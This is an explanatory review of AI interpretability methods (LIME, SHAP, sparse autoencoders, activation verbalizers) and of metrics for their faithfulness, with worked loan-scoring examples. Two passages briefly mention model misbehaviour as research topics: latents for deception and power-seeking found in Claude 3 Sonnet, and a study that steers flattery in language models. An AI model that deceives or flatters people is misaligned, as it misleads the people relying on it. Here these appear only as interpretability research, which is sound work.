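# Measuring the Quality of AI Explanations: LIME, SHAP and Newer Interpretability Tools Compared on Faithfulness, Specificity, Usefulness and Trust

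## What LIME, SHAP and the newer tools produce

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show why a model gave a particular output, or what the model represents internally while it computes one. A linear regression with five variables needs no separate explanation because people can read its coefficients directly. Forests of a thousand decision trees and neural networks with billions of parameters are too large to read this way, and people want reasons for their outputs in medicine, lending and law.

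An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of this kind. The older methods work on a model's inputs without examining its internals. An input feature is one piece of what the model receives, such as an applicant's income, a word or a patch of an image. The two best-known older methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), give each input feature a number for its contribution to one output, and the list of these numbers is called an attribution. The newer methods, which include sparse autoencoders and activation verbalizers, describe what happens inside the model between input and output. Researchers developed these two mostly for large language models.

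Researchers judge both families by similar qualities: faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does), specificity (how well it picks out the thing it names and nothing else), usefulness to readers, and readers' trust in it. It is hard to measure any of these without knowing what each method outputs and how it computes that output.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only requires being able to run the model. LIME relies on the idea that a complicated function often looks simple close up, just as a short stretch of a curve looks like a straight line.

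The procedure starts from one input and rewrites it as a set of on-off switches that a person can understand. For a text, each switch is the presence or absence of a word. For an image, it is a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then makes a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of switches turned off (words deleted, patches greyed out), runs the model on every copy and records the outputs. Copies that keep most of the original receive a high weight and heavily altered ones a low weight. Finally LIME fits a simple model, nearly always a linear one, to the recorded outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

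L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model under study, z an altered copy, z′ its pattern of switches and π(z) the closeness weight. The sum L is the simple model's squared error, with more weight on copies close to the original input. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it a hard limit of K words or superpixels. Lasso regression picks the K, and a least-squares fit that uses the closeness weights then sets their coefficients. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is a width that must be chosen.

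The best-known LIME example is a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure was correct for the held-back messages, but it was no guide to how the classifier would do on text from elsewhere.

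Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME's design. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of superpixels will explain it, since the tone is in all of them. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear explanation will fit it well. The method still spread widely. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing it by January 2025.

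For tabular data, the unit of a LIME coefficient depends on a setting. By default, the software sorts each numerical column into quartiles and fits the linear model to membership of those bins. Patel (2026) turned the binning off to compare SHAP and LIME on American census records in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Each coefficient for a numerical column then became a slope, such as the change in predicted probability per standard deviation of age. Patel drew 5,000 altered copies for each explanation, which is a typical number.

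### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally and whose contributions depend on who else is playing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies his method with input features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

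Write v(S) for the model's output when only the input features in the set S are known, and d for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every set S that leaves i out. The right-hand bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The factorials look forbidding but have a plain meaning, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, spell out: if the features arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. So the Shapley value is the average amount by which a feature moves the output on arrival, over all possible orders of arrival.

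Whatever the order, the steps lead from the output with nothing known, called the base value, to the model's actual output. The values must therefore add up:

base value + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x)

Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature be assigned zero, and that a feature's assigned value not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They proved that, among methods that assign one number to each feature, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. The proof is a strong argument for SHAP if one accepts the conditions, but it assumes a fixed definition of v and doesn't help in choosing one.

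Choosing v(S) is difficult because most models cannot run with a feature such as income missing. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the expected output given the known features, then approximated it by assuming that the features are independent. The software fills the gaps with values from background records and averages the outputs. Exact values are also slow to compute because they require the output for all 2^d sets, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. For tree-based models, TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly by using the structure of the trees. For other models, KernelSHAP samples some of the sets and fits a regression to them. Patel's KernelSHAP runs sampled 1,500 sets and averaged each over 40 background records, and the values added up to within rounding error in all 3,240 explanations. KernelSHAP imposes that condition on the regression, so this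 result is not evidence that the individual values are right.

### One loan application, two attributions

A toy model makes the difference between the methods visible. Suppose a bank scores applicants on three yes-or-no inputs: A, a steady income; B, a clean repayment record; and C, an application made online. The score is

f = 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.4AB

Every applicant starts with a score of 0.2. A steady income (A) adds 0.3. A clean record (B) adds 0.4, but only for an applicant who also has a steady income. The third input, C, adds nothing. An applicant with all three therefore scores 0.9, which is 0.7 more than the baseline applicant, who has none of them. Of that 0.7, 0.3 belongs to A and 0.4 belongs to A and B jointly. An explanation that gives one number per input has to divide the 0.4 somehow.

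C never adds anything, so only the order of A and B matters for the Shapley values. If A comes first, it adds 0.3 and B then adds 0.4. If B comes first, it adds nothing and A then adds 0.7. The two orders are equally likely, so A's Shapley value is (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5, B's is (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2, and C's is zero. The values sum to 0.7, as required.

Three switches allow only eight combinations, so LIME does not need to sample them. The applicant's own combination has a weight of 1, and each input removed multiplies the weight by 1/4, which matches LIME's usual exponential weight with a width σ of about 0.85. The best-fitting linear model is then −0.056 + 0.62A + 0.32B, with a coefficient of zero for C.

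A theorem about cooperative games explains these figures. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, studied linear fits whose weights multiply in this way. Each coefficient equals the average contribution of its input when every other input is independently present with a fixed probability p. Here the weight is 1 for "present" and 1/4 for "removed", so p is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8. A adds 0.7 when B is present and 0.3 when it is not, so its coefficient is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. B adds 0.4 when A is present and nothing otherwise, so its coefficient is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

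The two results differ only because the methods count B as present at different rates when calculating A's contribution. LIME counts B as present 80% of the time, because its weights are concentrated around an applicant who has B. The Shapley calculation counts B as present half the time, because B comes before A in half of the orders. Marichal and Mathonet also show that the Shapley value is the average of the weighted coefficients over every p from 0 to 1, so it gives no extra weight to any particular distance from the applicant.

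Each attribution, together with its constant term, is a straight-line stand-in for the model, and the two stand-ins fit in different places:

| A | B | Model's score | LIME weight (C kept) | LIME's line: −0.056 + 0.62A + 0.32B | Shapley line: 0.2 + 0.5A + 0.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.884 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.564 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.264 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1/16 | −0.056 | 0.2 |

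LIME's line stays close to the model for the applicant and near neighbours but is far off at the baseline, where it predicts a negative score. The Shapley line is exact at the applicant and the baseline, and off by 0.2 at both points between. LIME's coefficients add up to 0.94, well over the 0.7 gap, which is not an error because they are slopes near the applicant and need not add up to any particular total. The coefficient of 0.62 therefore does not mean that A was responsible for 0.62 of the score.

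The two methods are more closely related than this makes them look. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression produces Shapley values when it uses one particular set of weights, and KernelSHAP is that regression. With three inputs, the formula gives the same weight, 1/3, to all six combinations in which some inputs are present and some are not. The full and empty combinations get infinite weight, which forces the line through both. Solving the regression for the loan model returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Lundberg and Lee criticized LIME for choosing its own weights by rule of thumb, which breaks local accuracy, consistency or both. That criticism is fair if the goal is to divide a gap in scores among the inputs, but it matters less if the goal is to learn how the score responds to small changes in this applicant's file.

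Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) generalised this point in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showing that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a linear model to the original and differ only in the neighbourhood they fit it over and the error they minimise. They also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If the model is not linear, then for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the gap between the model and the best linear approximation to it. The question of whether A's true contribution is 0.5 or 0.62 therefore has no answer unless a neighbourhood is specified.

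The baseline matters as much as the weights. If we compare the same applicant with someone who has a steady income but no clean record, the baseline score is 0.5 and the gap shrinks to 0.4. The Shapley values then become 0 for A and 0.4 for B. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case under the heading "disagreement without error".

The numbers can also change with the definition of "absent". Suppose that half the bank's past applicants had both a steady income and a clean record and the other half had neither. The average score is then 0.55, which leaves 0.35 to explain. If the software fills gaps with values from past records and ignores the link between A and B, as KernelSHAP does by default, A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.10. If it uses the link, either fact reveals the other, so each gets 0.175. The first calculation follows the model's formula, including its scores for applicants with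 only one of the two qualities, though the bank has never had such an applicant. The second uses only combinations found in the records, but it gives B as much credit as A because B indicates that A is present.

All of these numbers are local, meaning that they concern one applicant. Someone with a clean record and no steady income scores 0.2, the same as the baseline, and all of that person's Shapley values are zero. B therefore contributes 0.2 for one applicant and nothing for another. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that features that matter globally may not matter in a given case, and vice versa. To give users a sense of the model's global behaviour, they proposed showing a small set of varied cases, each with its explanation. A later method, SAGE, applies Shapley's formula to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset to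 measure how much each input feature contributes to its predictive performance.

### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

Nothing described so far has required looking inside the model. A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a vector called its activation, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that later layers use. A language model computes one activation at every layer for every token, which is a word or part of a word.

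In some layers, each number in the vector is the output of a single neuron. Finding out what each neuron responds to sometimes makes the vector readable, but often it does not, because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports finding a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

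The leading explanation is superposition. A space with thousands of dimensions has vastly more directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another than exactly perpendicular. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, and represent more concepts than it has neurons. The concepts interfere with one another a little, which is tolerable as long as few of them are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small artificial networks. It described superposition as likely to occur in real models too, but the detailed geometry as much less certain to carry over. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents superposition as a hypothesis, though it adds that directions have in many cases proved easier to interpret than neurons.

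Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without it. Their example is a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model is certain there and must guess among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two of the four, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so here it favors the second neuron, which is harder to read. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build language models with readable neurons from the start, but results like this persuaded them to decompose ordinary models after training instead.

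### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that carries out this decomposition. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. (The research papers mostly say "feature", which invites confusion with input features.) An encoder computes how strongly each latent fires on the activation x, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the result:

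aᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ aᵢ dᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or on to some positive degree. The vector dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the w's, d's and b's over a very large collection of activations, while the language model itself stays fixed, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes the use of many latents, and λ sets the balance between the two. The right-hand term multiplies each aᵢ by the length of dᵢ because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking every aᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate.

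For example, two neurons might have the activation (3, 4), and the dictionary might hold three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first direction plus four of the second rebuild the activation exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five units of (0.6, 0.8) also rebuild it exactly, with a penalty of 5λ. The penalty therefore favors the second option, which represents the activity of both neurons with one latent.

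Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% uncaptured. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired, compared with 2% in the smallest.

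The training objective doesn't refer to meaning or to the language model's output. A trained latent is a number and a direction. A person or another language model usually labels it later by looking through the inputs on which it fires most strongly. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists this method alongside experiments that alter the latent and observe the effects. Templeton and colleagues named latent 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary after the Golden Gate Bridge because it fired most strongly on passages about the bridge. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the dictionary on text alone. A newer method, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), trains a language model to write the label from the latent's direction, without example texts. A label from any of these methods is a hypothesis, and scoring it is a separate step.

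SAEs produce both global and local explanations. The dictionary and its labels are global, since a latent is supposed to mean the same thing wherever it fires, while the list of latents that fire on one token is local.

### Ablation, steering and verbalizers

A latent can fire alongside a behaviour without helping to produce it. To test whether it contributes, researchers intervene on the activation and record how the output changes. They can ablate the latent by subtracting its contribution, aᵢdᵢ, from the activation before the model continues. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the latent's direction, so that the activation h becomes h + α·dᵢ, where α sets the strength of the steering. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, uses this technique and notation. Both methods leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that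 the SAE failed to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues found that steering along their latents changed Claude's output in ways that fitted the labels.

LIME and SHAP always involve interventions, because they alter copies of an input, such as a text or loan file, and record the model's output for each one. With an SAE, intervening is a separate experiment, and researchers can produce a labeled dictionary of features without running it.

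Activation verbalizers work without the dictionary. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer jointly with a reconstructor, a second model that turns the verbalizer's description back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes that plain English replaces the learned code in this design.

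### Claims about outputs and claims about representations

An attribution and a labelled latent make different kinds of claim about why a model did what it did. "A contributed 0.5" is a claim about inputs and one output. Shapley values for the loan model depend only on the scores it returns, so two networks that return identical scores for every applicant receive identical values, however differently they compute them. For example, one network might have a latent that fires when income and repayment record are both good, while the other keeps the two facts apart until its last layer. The attribution of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 is correct for both, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

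The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is a claim that a certain direction in the model's activations represents the bridge. The label can be correct even if that latent had no influence on the answer the user received. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents for deception and power-seeking, cautioned that a model may know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying. For example, a latent for deception might fire because the model is reading a crime novel. Researchers can test an attribution by changing the inputs and recording the output. Testing a label takes texts with and without the thing it names, and researchers must also intervene on the latent before they can use the label to explain an output.

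## Faithfulness: whether the explanation matches the model

Researchers usually test whether an attribution is faithful to a model by changing some of the inputs and comparing the model's response with what the attribution implies. They have proposed many metrics based on this idea, and two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. On the loan model, for example, LIME beats SHAP on one reasonable test and loses on another.

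### Faithful and plausible explanations

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. They imagined a system that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Readers find a highlighted noun more convincing than a highlighted comma, so they tend to accept the right answers and doubt the wrong ones. People in a user study would approve of these explanations and work better with them, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

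That case is invented, but some real systems come fairly close to it. Developers can train a second network on explanations that people wrote, then use it to explain the first model's decisions. The second network learns what people accept as a reason, but its training doesn't guarantee that the reasons match the first model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a defendant's risk score and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), describes plausibility as a kind of persuasion and calls its pursuit an ethical issue.

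They drew two practical rules from the distinction. A test of faithfulness should not rely on people's ratings of how good an explanation is, because people can't judge whether it matches the model unless they already understand the model. The test also should not rely on human labels of the right answer. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's stamp on the X-ray, a faithful explanation points to the stamp, even though the stamp is a bad reason for the diagnosis.

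Jacovi and Goldberg also recommended measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation is simpler than the model and so loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input where it goes wrong.

Their definition refers to the model's "reasoning process", which most tests of LIME and SHAP can't measure. These tests only run the model and record its outputs, so in the metrics below, an explanation is faithful if it matches the model's behaviour.

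### Metrics that remove inputs

Here f(x) is the model's score for the output under study, such as the probability of the class it predicted. The notation x∖S means the input with the features in the set S removed, and x_S means the input with only those features kept. Removing a feature means deleting it or replacing it with a stand-in such as zero, an average or a random value.

Some explanations name a set of important features without giving them numbers. Researchers call such a set a rationale, R, and they can turn an attribution into one by taking its top k features. Two metrics score a rationale:

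comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x_R)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning the score drops sharply when the rationale is removed, and, despite the name, low sufficiency, meaning the score barely drops when the model sees only the rationale.

A deletion curve repeats the first calculation for a growing set. With S_k for the top k features, it plots f(x∖S_k) as k rises from zero, and a steep early fall counts in the explanation's favour. A common summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the drops over the first L steps:

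AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [ f(x) − f(x∖S_k) ], for k from 0 to L

An insertion curve instead starts from an empty input, such as a heavily blurred photograph, restores the top features one at a time and plots f(x_{S_k}). A steep early rise is good.

Applied to an attribution, all of these metrics use only the order of the features. Infidelity also uses the numbers, by treating the attribution as a forecast. If the features in S have attributions that add up to 0.5, then removing them should lower the score by 0.5. The metric is the average squared error of such forecasts, so lower is better:

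infidelity = E[ ( Σ φᵢ − [ f(x) − f(x∖S) ] )² ], with the sum over the features i in S

E is the average over whichever removals the evaluator chooses. The general formula also covers partial changes, such as a slightly lower income.

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) is a test for a whole dataset. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, took the top t percent of features out of every training and test example, trained a new model f_t from scratch on what was left and measured how well it did:

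ROAR(t) = accuracy of f_t on the altered test examples

The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method, since it must have found the features that carried the information.

### Scoring the loan model

The loan model returns 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.4AB, and the applicant has all three inputs, A, B and C. SHAP gives them the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and LIME gives them 0.62, 0.32 and 0. Both methods rank A first and B second, so every metric that uses only the order scores the two explanations equally. Deleting A lowers the model's output from 0.9 to 0.2, and deleting B and C after it changes nothing further. When the inputs are restored in the same order, A raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5 and B raises it to 0.9.

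Infidelity can separate them. The table compares the actual drop for each possible removal with the two forecasts:

| Removed | Actual drop | SHAP's forecast | LIME's forecast | SHAP's squared error | LIME's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.0064 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.0064 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.0576 |
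| A and C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.0064 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.0064 |
| A, B and C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.0576 |

Whether SHAP or LIME has the lower mean squared error depends on how many inputs the evaluator removes at once. LIME's error is much lower when the evaluator removes one input at a time (0.004, against 0.027 for SHAP) and only slightly lower when the evaluator removes pairs (0.023 against 0.027). When the evaluator removes every input together, SHAP's error is 0 and LIME's is 0.058.

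The design of each method explains these results. LIME fits its line mainly to close neighbours of the applicant, and removing a single feature produces one of these neighbours. Shapley values have to add up to the whole gap of 0.7, so SHAP always passes the test that removes everything.

A perfect score on either test also does not guarantee that an attribution is faithful. On the first test, an attribution that lists the drops from single removals, 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, has an infidelity of 0, although its values add up to 1.1. On the second, an attribution that gives the whole 0.7 to C also scores 0, although the model ignores C. Mixing several kinds of removal catches such cases, but which attribution scores best then depends on the mixture the evaluator chooses. With KernelSHAP's weights, the best attribution is given by the Shapley values.

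Scores for rationales can conflict more sharply. Suppose a second model returns 1 if an applicant has A or B and 0 otherwise, and the applicant has both. The rationale {A} gets the best possible sufficiency, 0, because A alone keeps the score at 1. It also gets the worst possible comprehensiveness for this model, 0, because B keeps the score at 1 when A is removed. Both results are correct, because A is enough to produce the output but is not necessary. If the model required both A and B, the same rationale would get the best comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency.

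### Three choices inside every metric

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give this kind of conflict an exact definition. Two metrics are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and some input, there are two explanations that they put in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent in every pairing. Their proof uses one small model with four on-off inputs and a score of 20 when all four are on. Switching an input on never lowers the score, so the conflict doesn't depend on a perverse model. They score three attributions, using single removals for infidelity and the top two inputs as the rationale:

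| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The top one exactly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but keeping only its two highest-ranked inputs preserves just 1 of the 20 points.

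A constructed example proves that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compares metrics on tabular classification problems and also describes a user with many metrics but no clear way to proceed.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the reversals to three choices: which altered inputs to run the model on (the comparisons), how to score each response (the assessment), and how to combine the results into one number (the aggregation). Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in their comparisons, since comprehensiveness removes a single set of features and AOPC removes a series of growing sets. Assessments differ too. A large drop in the model's output scores better on comprehensiveness, while a drop close to the attribution's forecast scores better on infidelity. Aggregation usually means averaging,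 but faithfulness correlation instead measures how closely the forecasts and the actual drops rise and fall together. Doubling every number in an attribution leaves that correlation unchanged but can make the attribution's infidelity score much worse.

They argue that better measurement cannot settle which metric is correct, because the word "faithful" leaves open what an explanation asserts. People can read the rationale {A} as "A is enough" or as "the model needs A", and the right metric depends on the reading. The loan example supports this argument. They also maintain that the metrics share one standard of accuracy, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the shared standard is partly a result of how they selected the metrics. Their framework only admits metrics that compare a fixed model's scores on an input and on altered versions of it, which excludes ROAR because it changes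 the model.

### The reasons on a credit-denial notice

American lenders already face this choice when they refuse credit and must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The interpretation does not prescribe a single method for selecting the reasons, but it gives two examples. A lender may list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those at or slightly above the pass mark.

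Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the factors listed on the notice, and the bank later filed a patent application. Their procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then divides the gap in scores among the factors and lists those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this ranks possible notices exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would, and they ask whether the law and its purposes justify the choices built into it.

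They favour a reference profile close to the pass mark for two reasons. A notice explains why the lender refused credit rather than granting it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. The bank's procedure permits such a profile, but its illustration used a stronger one, set at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every input.

They find no such answer for interactions. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between the interacting pair, 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the figure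 for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking the factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve works in this case but fails in another. If an applicant has two faults and either is enough to trigger the full penalty, as in the "A or B" model, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would rank as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. They argue from the legal texts and the purposes of the notices, but they have no study of what applicants do with different notices, which would be useful evidence.

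### How often LIME and SHAP disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict, by which they meant different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs. All but one said that the sizes of the numbers can't be compared between methods, which is true of LIME and SHAP.

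Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. Agreement varied enormously with the kind of data:

- On photographs divided into ready-made regions, LIME and KernelSHAP nearly matched. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, and on average they shared 95% of their top features.
- On news texts, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
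- On criminal-risk records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had rankings with a negative correlation for some defendants.

Sampling noise is unlikely to have caused the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues took enough samples that adding more barely changed the results, and they calculated the Shapley values exactly for the seven-feature records. The disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression. We would expect this if the methods fit lines over different neighbourhoods, because the choice of neighbourhood matters more when the model curves.

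In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for criminal-risk predictions and asked which one they would rely on when the two conflicted. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time. They explained their choices 33% of the time by a general preference for one method, based on its theory or its more recent publication. Another 32% of the time, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which favors plausible explanations. They cited the custom of using LIME and SHAP on tabular data 23% of the time.

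Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested a faithfulness metric. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no answer, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people. This is weak evidence about the profession as a whole, though nothing in the interviews contradicts the figure.

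One response is to train the model so that explanation methods disagree less, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement. This spares users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but it changes the model, and two methods that agree can both be wrong about it. A conflict also does not show that either method has failed, as the loan example illustrates.

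### Models that make the same predictions

Attributions can also differ when the method stays the same and the model changes. Suppose again that every past loan applicant had both a steady income and a clean record or had neither. On these past records, the original model gives the same outputs as two other models, 0.2 + 0.7A and 0.2 + 0.7B. All three give 0.9 to applicants with both qualities and 0.2 to those with neither. Their attributions for an applicant with both still differ, although each is faithful to its own model. Compared with an applicant who has neither quality, the Shapley values of A and B are 0.5 and 0.2 for the original model, 0.7 and 0 for 0.2 + 0.7A, and 0 and 0.7 for 0.2 + 0.7B.

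*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 93,510 comparisons between models with identical predictions across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Tree-based models mostly agreed with one another, and the larger conflicts were between tree-based and linear models. In one example, both kinds of model rate a defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions rank first in the tree-based model's attribution and age ranks first in the linear model's.

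Some researchers would count this against SHAP. Jacovi and Goldberg identified a common assumption that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, which implies that a faithful method would explain them identically. But Thackshanaramana's models only had to give the same yes-or-no answer for each record in the dataset. They could still differ in their underlying scores and on the artificial records that SHAP creates when it fills gaps, as the three loan models do. The result is therefore weak evidence that SHAP is unfaithful, but better evidence that a lender's choice between two equally accurate models can change the reasons applicants receive, even if it changes no decision.

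To check whether such differences are real, one can test each model directly. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and 85 to predict the quality of red wines. They kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. They then shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and compared each model's response with its SHAP and LIME attributions:

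| Result | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature does not move the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between attribution and response | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Two models share a top feature but respond to it in opposite directions | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Two models have different top features, without a matching difference in response | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
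| Features with near-zero attributions that still have an effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Responses to the top two features are out of proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random attributions had a rank correlation of about zero, so both methods capture something real about the models, though less for wine. The order of the features is more reliable than the sizes of the attributions.

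LIME scores a little better than SHAP on most rows, but these tests have the same bias as the single removals from the loan model. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. A feature at its average therefore gets a SHAP value of zero, no matter how much the prediction would change if the feature did. The test counts that zero as an error, even though it is the feature's correct share of the gap between this prediction and the average one.

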